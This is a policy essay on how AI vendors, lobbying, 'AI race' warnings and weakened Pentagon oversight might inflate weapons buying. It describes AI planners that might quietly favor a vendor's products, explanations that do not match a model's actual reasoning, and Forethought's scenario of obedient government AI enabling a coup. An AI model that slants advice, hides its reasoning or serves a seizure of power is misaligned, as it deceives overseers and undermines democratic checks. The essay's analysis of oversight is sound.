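The AI industry's largest political donations have been about regulation. The political committee Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Much of the money came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Andreessen Horowitz also invests in Anduril, so a legislator who relied on the firm's donations might hesitate to cut an order for Anduril's drones, but this is speculation, and the donations are not evidence of it.

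People also move between the companies and the government. Michael Obadal left Anduril to become under secretary of the Army in 2025. The same year, the Army commissioned Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, and OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it on technology. Such people know things that career officials may not, but they may also sincerely think of military problems in terms of the products they have built.

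### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government can also put pressure on its suppliers. After Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions on military use, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk on March 3, 2026, under two laws. The company challenged both decisions in court.

Anthropic won the first case in California on August 27, when a judge found the supply chain risk designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The order left the military free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). But the Pentagon could not punish the company beyond the disputed contract.

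Anthropic lost the second case on September 25, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in this case covers "any person", whereas the law in the California case concerned sabotage by an "adversary". The majority did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The evidence they accepted included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at a government agency.

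Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had still not decided, and Morse thought it would probably agree (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. The court still held that the company could influence the model, because it had trained it and could in theory send updates. A company that can train a model to refuse a task could presumably also train it to favor a product. None of these accounts mentions any sign that Claude had slanted purchasing advice.

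### How a vendor could influence a requirement

Suppose a ministry buys planning software from a company that also makes interceptors. The software comes with performance figures for each competing interceptor, and the company supplied the figures for its own. When the software drafts the specification, it might require a data format that only the company's interceptors use, because the ministry's other equipment already uses it. The software then simulates the competing products using the same performance figures. An official who checked the result would see that the company's product met the requirement best, even though nobody had told the software to favor it.

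The performance figures can affect both how many interceptors the ministry buys and which company it buys them from. In the earlier example, the air force needed 600 interceptors, at a cost of $2.4 billion. Suppose the figure of 600 relied on the company's claim that its interceptor works 80 percent of the time. A competitor's $5 million interceptor really does work that often, but 600 of those would cost $3 billion, so the company wins the contract.

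Tests then show the company's interceptor works only 70 percent of the time. Two per missile would let 9 percent through, more than the 5 percent the air force allows, so the ministry has to buy a third interceptor for each of the 300 missiles. It ends up with 900 interceptors for $3.6 billion. The air force needs all 900 to meet its declared goal, so this isn't overbuilding. But the exaggeration has cost the ministry $600 million and led it to buy 300 more interceptors than it would have needed from the competitor. A rival country that counted the interceptors might decide it needed more missiles.

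Defense contractors have exaggerated what their weapons can do before. William Hartung, a longtime critic of Pentagon spending, cites a government audit of the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon and its contractors had claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target, but the auditors found that the air campaign delivered an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target it destroyed.

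No public record shows a vendor's AI writing a requirement for the vendor's own weapons. Thunderforge, Scale AI's planning prototype, comes closest, because Anduril is a partner and supplies modeling software. But commanders would use Thunderforge to plan operations, and someone else would decide what to buy. CFR's *DoD’s AI Balancing Act* recommends that the Pentagon develop its own technical staff to test vendors' claims instead of relying on demonstrations. In the interceptor example, such a staff could have found the 70 percent figure before the ministry chose a supplier.

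### Software that is hard to replace

A ministry that depends on one company's software may find that switching costs more than staying. Suppose it pays $100 million a year and a competitor offers an equally good system for $80 million a year. Moving the data, retraining staff and running both systems for a while would cost $150 million. Over five years, the ministry would save $100 million on the price but spend $150 million on the move, so it stays. The current supplier could raise its price to almost $110 million a year and still be cheaper over those five years.

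This kind of dependence leads to high software bills, but not necessarily to large arsenals. It would affect the number of weapons if the software worked only with certain drones or missiles, or if a ministry that doubted the software's recommendations had no other system to use.

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic gives some idea of how long it takes to replace a supplier. The deadline for ending all its activities with the company was September 30, 2026, according to Mondaq. That was almost seven months after Hegseth declared the company a risk to national security. Palantir's Maven would be harder to replace than a language model, which is probably one of the easier parts because several companies sell similar ones.

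Military officers also worry about this dependence, though mainly because a supplier might withhold something they need. *A retired general's warning* (Dees, 2026), an opinion article by a retired Army general, says in its full title that America "can't fight the AI arms race on tech it doesn't control". A government that built its own planner would no longer be subject to the supplier's interests, but it would depend on whichever agency built the planner.

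### Warnings of an AI gap with China

Companies can also increase demand by warning that a rival is ahead or soon will be. In January 2025, the day after attending President Trump's inauguration, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the advertisement linked to a letter about China's surging AI capabilities and America's risk of falling behind, with a five-point plan for winning. Scale AI received the Thunderforge contract in March, but it was already a defense contractor, so the timing is weak evidence that the advertisement helped.

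Similar warnings come from research groups with ties to the industry. SCSP's *Offset-X* (2023) proposed a "technology-centered" defense strategy to close a "deterrence credibility gap" with China. The group's later report, *Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025), lists Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as its chair. Schmidt has also founded a drone company. Readers should know about his financial interest, though it doesn't make the warning false.

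Wang's suggestion that China was close behind holds up fairly well. Four months after the advertisement, Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) judged that Chinese models were probably three to six months behind American ones. The company, which sells threat intelligence, expected very close competition and thought Chinese systems might sometimes do better in particular sectors. But it considered China unlikely to take a lasting lead by 2030, because of problems with chips, computing power and spreading the technology through the economy. Wang's claim that America risked falling behind is harder to test, since any leader runs that risk.

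Claims that China was already ahead proved less accurate. Fox News' *Former Pentagon official 'not surprised' by Chinese launch* reported that Nicolas Chaillan, who had just left his post as the Air Force's chief software officer, warned in 2021 that the United States was running out of time to catch up with China in AI. Chaillan later founded a company that sells AI to government agencies. In 2022, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the United States and its allies dominated the semiconductor supply chain and the most influential AI research. More than 85 percent of Chinese doctoral students in the United States stayed there after graduating.

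The Air Force Times opinion article *When it comes to military AI, there is no second place* (2024) asked Congress for more money and said that China was "already ahead" in many respects, giving shipbuilding as its example. China's navy had become larger than America's, but that is an argument for building ships and provides little evidence about AI.

The Bulletin article compares talk of an "AI gap" to the missile gap. In 1961 American ICBMs outnumbered Soviet ones by about ten to one, so the alarmists were wrong about which country was ahead. Anyone who thought America had to catch up in AI made the same kind of mistake. The comparison has limits, because an AI lead of a few months is much easier to lose than a tenfold lead in missiles. An AI lead is also easier to check, because anyone can test a publicly available Chinese model, while nobody in Washington could test a Soviet missile.

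Military uses of AI are harder to judge from outside. In the same article, AI expert Missy Cummings points out that a state can fake AI advances fairly easily. Its rivals might then spend heavily to match capabilities that don't exist.

Some people inside the defense establishment are skeptical as well. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, challenges the "AI arms race" narrative in CNAS's podcast *Scaling Laws* (2025). He also advises SCSP, so his doubts are harder to dismiss as an outsider's. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition is real but questions whether finishing first would bring a permanent advantage.

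As evidence about the models has improved, some warnings have shifted to things that are harder to measure. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*, Aaron Estes of the cybersecurity company Binary Defense says a three-month lead can vanish if the other side is better at putting AI to military use. He may be right, but outsiders can't readily compare how well the American and Chinese armed forces use AI, so people could repeat claims about a gap for years without good evidence.

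A planner cannot determine how many weapons to buy from a warning about AI, even an accurate one. On May 14, 2026, Anthropic published a paper contrasting a commanding American lead in 2028 with a near tie, which Anthropic said would result in "authoritarian AI leadership". ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes several of the paper's assumptions, including that the decisive technology will arrive within two years. Anthropic's proposed remedy was to stop Chinese laboratories from getting advanced chips, which would hinder its competitors but would not enlarge the American arsenal.

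### The case for the newcomers

Many of the new companies want to replace expensive weapons with cheap ones. A Pentagon official told senators that Castelion, a young missile company, was developing hypersonic missiles for less than $500,000 each, compared with $50 million for current ones, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The missile is still in development, however, so that price may not hold. The Navy has awarded Castelion $105 million to continue fitting it to a fighter aircraft.

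AI-guided drones are already in use. The Army has sent nearly 10,000 to the Middle East since the war with Iran began, officials told ABC News. An analyst quoted in the same report said the drones were probably less reliable than Tomahawk cruise missiles but cost a fraction as much.

Established contractors' interests can also leave a country with too few weapons. The Hoover Institution argues that the procurement system leads them to prefer predictable short-term profits over spare factories and new technology. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, finds that America's weakness against China lies in production, not innovation, and calls for more munitions, drones and submarines. If this is right, companies that lobby for those weapons are pushing the arsenal toward the size the country needs.

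The newcomers' pricing may also help. Traditional contracts for developing a weapon often repay the company's costs and add a fee, which gives it little reason to save money. Anduril says it develops products with its own money and sells them at a fixed price, which would give it a reason to keep costs down. But a fixed price doesn't remove the incentive to sell more. If a drone costs $300,000 to make and sells for $400,000, an order for 1,000 more earns the maker $100 million whether or not the government needs them.

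Cheap weapons would reduce spending only if they replaced expensive ones. Hartung expects legislators to defend spending on the aircraft carriers, bombers and fighters that provide jobs in their districts. The easiest compromise would be to buy both and increase the budget. Overbuilding is about the number of weapons rather than their price, so a state could spend less than before and still buy far more missiles than its declared purpose requires.

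For the largest AI laboratories, defense is a small business. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. In February 2026, when the dispute began, the company said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. The share was therefore at most

100 / 14,000 ≈ 0.7 percent.

Palantir, by comparison, got just over 40 percent of its 2025 revenue from the U.S. government, including civilian agencies. Such a company has much more reason to care about the size of the military budget.

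The 0.7 percent understates what Anthropic had at stake, though. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, relays the company's claim that its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business because military contractors also had to stop using its models. No court has confirmed that figure. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, so a large laboratory can survive losing the Pentagon's favor. A smaller supplier that watched the dispute might agree to whatever the Pentagon asked for.

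### More weapons or a different winner

Most evidence about lobbying concerns who won a contract, which doesn't show whether lobbying increased the total bought. Suppose a ministry plans to buy 600 drones from one company and 400 from another, but the first company lobbies and sells 700. If the second company's order falls to 300, the first has taken business from a competitor. If the second company still sells 400, the lobbying has enlarged the force. The first company's sales are the same in both cases.

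Hartung gives an example involving the total military budget. A commission that Congress set up to review the 2018 defense strategy recommended increasing the budget by 3 to 5 percent a year above inflation, which would make it 34 to 63 percent larger after ten years. One of the commission's leaders sat on the board of Northrop Grumman, a major weapons maker, and most of the other members had advised the industry or worked for research institutes it funded. Congress then increased spending at about the recommended rate for several years.

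This suggests influence but doesn't prove it, because officials with no ties to the industry worried about China too. Growth of that size is also close to the rate that *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* treats as normal.

The end of the Cold War provides a better test, because the main threat disappeared while the contractors remained. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, joked that he was "running out of demons". Congress did cut the budget, which shows that the industry could not sustain it alone. The Pentagon then adopted a requirement to be able to fight two regional wars and, in Hartung's account, justified it by greatly overstating the strength of countries such as Iraq and North Korea. This is evidence that a requirement can outlast the threat behind it, but the armed services had as much reason to want that as the companies did.

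To isolate the effect of lobbying, researchers would need cases in which a company's influence changed while the intelligence, the declared purpose and the price stayed the same. For example, a company might lose its main supporter in Congress when a committee chair retires. If the military then bought the same number of drones from another company, the lobbying had affected only the choice of supplier. If the military repeatedly bought fewer drones in total after such losses, lobbying had probably been increasing the size of the force.

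AI planners could make such a comparison easier. A ministry could have the planner calculate a requirement twice, once with the vendor's performance figures and suggested scenarios and once with figures from the ministry's own tests, and see whether the number of weapons required changed. The ministry would need a record of everything the vendor supplied, including the training data and default settings, which companies often treat as trade secrets.

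## Whether civilian checks would hold

A ministry could calculate a requirement with and without a vendor's figures, but someone outside the planning staff would have to read the comparison and reject the larger number. During the Cold War, presidents, scientists, civilian analysts, legislators and protesters refused or reduced some of what the American military wanted. The stockpile passed 31,000 warheads anyway, so these checks were weak even when people did all the planning. AI planners could weaken them further, although the people checking their work could use AI too.

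### What limited Cold War requests

President Eisenhower checked the military mainly by capping its total budget and making the services compete for shares of it. He feared that unlimited military spending would damage the economy. In 1957, after Sputnik, a panel of outside experts proposed about $44 billion in extra spending over five years, more than half of it for fallout shelters, in a report that Paul Nitze helped write. Eisenhower rejected the shelters and much of the rest. In 1959 he also cut the Air Force's planned B-70 bomber back to a prototype.

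But the ceiling was on spending, and nuclear weapons cost less than the army divisions they replaced. The stockpile grew more than fifteenfold between 1953 and 1960, partly because Eisenhower was trying to save money.

Eisenhower also brought independent scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. In January 1967 President Johnson asked current and former science advisers and Pentagon research chiefs whether a defense against a Soviet missile attack would work and whether he should build it. They advised against it, and Johnson never ordered the defense of 25 or 50 cities. That September, with an election a year away, he approved the light system against China. The committee depended on presidents' support, and Richard Nixon abolished it in 1973, after some members had publicly opposed his plans for missile defense and a supersonic airliner.

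McNamara's civilian analysts could compare one service's weapon with another's, which no service had much reason to do. In 1962 he canceled Skybolt, a missile for Air Force bombers, because it was expensive, kept failing its tests and added little to what Minuteman and Polaris could do. He had less success limiting Minuteman. The journalist David Halberstam reported that McNamara agreed with White House aides who thought about 450 missiles would serve as well as the 950 he was proposing. When Kennedy asked why he wanted 950, McNamara reportedly said that Congress would not accept fewer.

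Congress often wanted more weapons than the president did. In 1962 the House Armed Services Committee tried to order the Air Force to spend $491 million on a version of the B-70 that McNamara opposed, and its chairman relented only after Kennedy appealed to him. But Congress also refused some requests. President Reagan wanted to deploy 100 MX missiles, and in 1985, after about a decade of argument over where to put them, Congress limited him to 50.

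Public protest worked best when people could see what they were protesting against. When the Army chose sites near Boston, Chicago and Seattle for its light missile defense, residents objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. Their protests led Nixon to move the system away from the cities in 1969 and use it to protect missile silos instead, but the Senate still narrowly approved it. In 1982 about a million people marched in New York for a freeze on nuclear weapons. The House endorsed a freeze the next year, but its resolution did not bind the president, and the new missile programs continued.

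Several of these refusals depended on money being scarce enough that someone had to choose. Most also took time; the arguments over missile defense and the MX went on for years. The scientists and analysts could refuse because they understood the weapons but didn't work for the services. Congress sometimes needed information from an insider. In 1968 Ernest Fitzgerald, a civilian cost analyst for the Air Force, told a congressional committee that a new transport aircraft would cost about $2 billion more than planned, and he then lost his job.

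### More plans, and reasons that are harder to check

AI could produce plans faster than reviewers can read them, and Pentagon officials already use it to write reports that Congress requires. Suppose that the services submit 40 requests a year, that a quarter are unjustified, and that a committee's staff can review all 40. The reviewers catch 80 percent of the unjustified requests and never refuse a good one. With AI, the services submit 200 requests of the same quality. The outcome depends on what happens to the ones nobody reads:

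| Case | Requests | Reviewed | Unjustified requests approved | Justified requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write and review | 40 | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| AI writes, and unread requests pass | 200 | 40 | 42 | 0 |
| AI writes, and unread requests fail | 200 | 40 | 2 | 120 |
| AI writes, and a less careful AI reviews | 200 | 200 | 20 | 0 |

In the last row, the AI reviewer catches only 60 percent of the unjustified requests. This is much better than letting unread requests pass, but ten times as many unjustified requests get through as before.

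Formally, American budgeting follows the third row, because the services can't spend money that Congress has not approved. But Congress votes on huge bills, and an item nobody has examined can pass with everything else. A legislature that expected many AI-written requests could vote separately on large new requirements, or fund nothing that its own staff had not reviewed. Either rule would delay some weapons the country needs.

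Eisenhower's budget ceiling would work better when the services submit many more requests. If the total is fixed, submitting five times as many requests doesn't bring them any more money, and each service has a reason to find fault with the others' plans. But the ceiling would not limit the number of weapons. A budget of $4 billion buys 1,000 missiles at $4 million each, and would buy 10,000 if AI helped engineers reduce the price to $400,000.

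Protesters might have less to organize against with drones than with missile defenses. Missile defenses need radars and launchers near someone's home, and preparing the sites takes months. An order for another 10,000 drones from an existing factory could go through without a public hearing.

Even reviewers with time to read a plan may still be unable to judge it. Classification kept much of the Cold War reasoning from the public and sometimes from auditors. With AI, reviewers also face the problem that a model's written explanation may not match how it reached its answer, as researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found. Human planners can misstate their reasons too, but a committee can question their colleagues. When the planner is an AI, reviewers are safer ignoring the explanation and rerunning the calculation, changing one assumption at a time.

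Checking an AI planner's figures requires access to the system or an independent copy of the calculation. If the reviewers' software comes from the company that built the planner, they may overlook the same problems as the planner, as well as rely on the same figures. The same could happen among agencies that all use one model. Congress buys its own software, so it could choose a different supplier.

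### American oversight since 2025

Defense Secretary Hegseth has reduced or reorganized several offices that review military plans, mostly citing speed and lower costs. One was the Office of Net Assessment, which had compared American forces with those of rivals since 1973 and tried to look decades ahead. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025), a memo of March 13, 2025 reassigned the office's employees and canceled its contracts. In *Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust*, Krepinevich put the office's staff at about a dozen and its research budget at roughly $20 million, and credited it with "often contrarian analysis".

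RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore research school, warned that closing the office would increase the risk of miscalculation about China. But the office was a limited check on overbuilding. Eliot Cohen, a former State Department official quoted in the New York Times (2025), wrote that some of its studies went to only one or two readers. Although independent, the office also did not always favor restraint. In the 1970s it supported the B-1 bomber, partly because the aircraft would make Moscow spend heavily on air defenses.

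In October 2025 The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form. But a Department of Defense (2026) list of officials from June still shows the office and its director's post as abolished, with no note of a restoration. Both could be true if the new office has no director who personally advises the secretary, or the list may be out of date.

The cuts to weapons testing have lasted longer. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to give the secretary independent assessments of whether major weapons work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that he said would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* reports that his memo left the office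 with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Before the cuts, the office had 126 civilian jobs.

The Pentagon's weapons-testing office also lost outside help when the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center, received notice ending all its work for the office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. Hegseth argued that an internal review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, both Democrats in Congress, called the cuts "dangerous" in a letter covered by Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

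A new director took over the test office in March 2026, but three months later GAO found that the office was monitoring only 15 of about 110 active programs on one fast-track purchasing route. Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026) reports this figure but not how many programs the office monitored before the cuts, so it doesn't show how much of the gap the cuts caused.

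Less testing can affect the size of a force as well as its quality. Without an independent test, a planner would have to calculate the force size needed from the company's own performance figures, which may be exaggerated.

The public can also see less of the testing. The Pentagon took 25 years of the office's annual reports off its public website, according to Lebanon24, citing the American magazine Responsible Statecraft. Officials explained that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details in the reports into a map of American weaknesses. The concern is reasonable, since AI is good at combining such details. But legislators' staff, journalists and researchers outside the government used the reports to find out which weapons were failing. Critics say some direct links still worked. If so, the removal inconvenienced American readers without keeping much from a determined rival.

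In August 2025 Hegseth also ended the main process for reviewing requirements across the services. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, made up of senior officers, had used it to approve what each service said it needed. Hegseth told the council to stop approving individual services' requirements as far as the law allowed, and he set up a new board to match funding to the military's most important problems. The old process was probably a poor check on overbuilding. GAO found in 2008 that almost every proposal was approved, and the services on the council had little reason to oppose one another.

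The Pentagon's new drone office could become a stronger check than that council, or it could become a way around Congress. A June 2026 memo gives it control of nearly all drone programs except the largest and has it report to the deputy secretary. Military Times reports that the office can make the services move money between programs and can stop any system from being fielded. A director who wanted restraint could use those powers much as McNamara used his. But everyone in the department must clear drone plans with the office before contacting lawmakers, so Congress is less likely to hear from a service that thinks another's request is excessive. The latest budget request includes $53.6 billion for autonomous drone platforms.

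Authority over new technology has also become more concentrated. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Realigns Innovation Offices* describes a January 2026 memo that disbanded three coordinating bodies and put technical direction under one official, Emil Michael. He leads the group of offices that develops and adopts new technology, including the Pentagon's AI office, and advises the secretary on whether the United States is gaining an advantage. Someone with both roles may find it hard to report that a favorite program isn't needed.

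Hegseth can't make all of his changes alone. *Reshaping Defense* (Cancian 2026) looks at seven more initiatives, including changes to drone purchasing, and notes that some face opposition and "all face a long process".

### Who would object

Human planners can refuse to write a misleading estimate, or report one to others. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI would remove much of this protection. Even dictators now need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, which spreads power across many people. If AI could do those jobs, a leader could replace the staff with systems loyal only to him. In one of the paper's scenarios, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch and has it prioritize presidential directives, with only minimal checks on their legality. Officials resign in protest, and AI takes over their work.

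The paper is about seizing power, which would take far more capable AI than exists now. Overbuilding would take much less. Suppose that 200 people know that a requirement depends on an exaggerated threat, and that each independently has a 1 percent chance of telling a legislator or a reporter. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent.

If AI reduced the staff to 20, the chance of anyone speaking out would fall to about 18 percent. Running thousands of copies of an obedient model would not raise it, because copies with the same instructions would all tend to keep quiet.

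Real people are less independent than this. When one person loses his job, as Fitzgerald did, his colleagues can become afraid to speak up. Disclosures can also make a threat seem larger than it is. The secret 1957 report that Eisenhower resisted soon leaked to the press, and its warnings fed the fear of a missile gap.

Forethought's argument faces good objections here. Leaders can already remove people who might object, and Hegseth cut the test office without replacing anyone with AI. Most Cold War planners did not want to object, because they believed in the threat. Forethought also expects pressure to make government AI follow the law and ethical norms instead of obeying leaders blindly. That would help prevent a coup, but it would do little to stop AI from recommending unnecessary missiles, because overbuilding is usually legal.

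In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) worry that power over decisions about acceptable risk is already changing hands. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of using speculative dangers and talk of an arms race to take over these decisions. In their view, the promise that AI could run much of the federal government has served to discredit career civil servants. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy technical experts should only measure risk, and elected institutions should decide how much of it to accept.

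Starr's rule applies well to AI defense planners, which can calculate what each damage expectancy requires and leave the choice to an accountable official. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, broad democratic deliberation mostly settled such questions during the Cold War. That may be truer of nuclear power plants than of nuclear war plans. A military officer set the damage criteria for the war plans largely out of auditors' sight, so an AI planner that hid such choices would be continuing a Cold War practice.

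AI planners could also be easier to question than people. A law could require them to answer Congress's auditors as fully as they answer a general, and to keep a record of every instruction and draft. Officers under orders are rarely free to answer auditors that fully, and their memories are less complete than such a record. Forethought recommends related safeguards, such as buying military AI from several suppliers, auditing systems for hidden loyalties and building technical expertise within the legislature.

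Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but it thinks one person acting alone can't remove some of them, including government oversight. The case of the test office suggests that one person can still weaken oversight without removing it. Hegseth could not simply abolish the office, because Congress had required it by law, but he could cut its civilian staff by three-quarters.

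### AI for auditors and legislators

Audit offices and legislatures have started to use AI, mostly to read documents. Brazil's federal audit court uses a program called Alice to scan government tender notices and flag suspicious ones, sometimes before anyone has signed a contract. The U.S. House of Representatives has software that processes legal language to show how a bill would change existing law. Neither tool can judge how many missiles a country needs, and there is no clear public example of a legislature using AI to calculate its own military requirements.

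Human analysts at the Congressional Budget Office already do part of the work of checking defense plans. In May 2025 the office estimated that space-based interceptors of the kind proposed for national missile defense would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, depending on the design. AI could greatly reduce the work of repeating such an estimate whenever the design changed, and of checking whether a smaller system would serve the same purpose.

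The air force's earlier request for 600 interceptors assumed two for each of 300 missiles. By varying the assumptions, an AI system could show an auditor that every ten missiles taken off the expected attack would save 20 interceptors and $80 million. Planning for 200 missiles instead of 300 would save $800 million. A committee could then question the air force about the size of the expected attack, the number that matters most, instead of arguing about the price of an interceptor.

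But the auditor could do this only if the air force disclosed the 300. If it sent just the final figure of 600 and classified the rest, the auditor would have to guess, even with an excellent model. A law giving auditors the planner's inputs might help more than a better model would. It would also put more secrets at risk of theft, so the auditors would need secure computers and staff with security clearances.

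Legislators would also have to want fewer weapons. A member with a bomber factory in the district could have AI write a persuasive case for more bombers in minutes. The 1962 committee had plenty of analysis when it tried to force McNamara to accept the B-70. Easily produced rival estimates would help most when a legislature had to keep to a fixed budget, because members who wanted the money for something else could use them to argue for fewer weapons.

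### Laws on human control

Existing rules on AI and nuclear weapons barely address who decides the size of the arsenal. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, cites the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Pentagon promised a "human in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. In its defense act for fiscal year 2025, Congress also made it policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

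These rules are meant to prevent a machine from starting a nuclear war by mistake. "Informing" a president's decision arguably includes drafting the attack options he would choose from, but it would be a stretch to include recommending, ten years earlier, how many warheads to build. Even if the rule did cover force planning, an official could satisfy it by signing a recommendation that nobody had checked.

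The same article argues that states confident they can retaliate are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. If that is right, an AI planner could argue for building more weapons on the grounds that this would help keep humans in control. Protecting existing weapons would often be the better response, since it can raise confidence without adding warheads.

The American rule that does apply to force size is the Constitution's much older ban on spending money that Congress has not appropriated. Congress could also bar funding for any requirement unless a named official has approved its main assumptions and auditors have received them. Such a law would work whether people or AI had done the planning.

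### China and Russia

Outside checks are much weaker in China and Russia. China's legislature votes on the military budget each year but has never rejected one, and it publishes few details about it. Russia's parliament votes on budgets that contain large secret sections. In both countries, anyone who wants a military request refused has to persuade the leadership from the inside.

Two Soviet cases show how much scientists' influence depended on the leaders. In 1967 Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, urged the leadership to accept the American proposal to limit missile defenses. They would not let him publish his argument, and they removed him from secret work after one of his essays appeared abroad the next year. In the 1980s a group of scientists led by Yevgeny Velikhov argued that Moscow could defeat a space-based American missile defense cheaply and did not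 need to copy it. Gorbachev was willing to listen, and the Soviet Union never built a full equivalent.

An AI planner might tell a leader in Beijing or Moscow things that frightened subordinates would not. The leader would also have his own reasons to audit the military. In 2024, the Chinese Communist Party expelled two former defense ministers for corruption. But he would control the system, so it would be more likely to expose officers who overcharged for missiles than to question his wish for more of them. Nobody outside the government could repeat the calculation and publish a different answer.

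A country with weak outside checks can still keep a small arsenal. For decades China had at most a few hundred warheads, while the United States, with a free press and a powerful Congress, built tens of thousands. China was poorer for much of that time, and its leaders thought a small force was enough. They have since expanded it, and no legislature or court stood in their way. If Chinese or Russian AI planners met less resistance than American ones and built more as a result, the American arsenal would grow in response under Richardson's equations, even if every check in Washington held.
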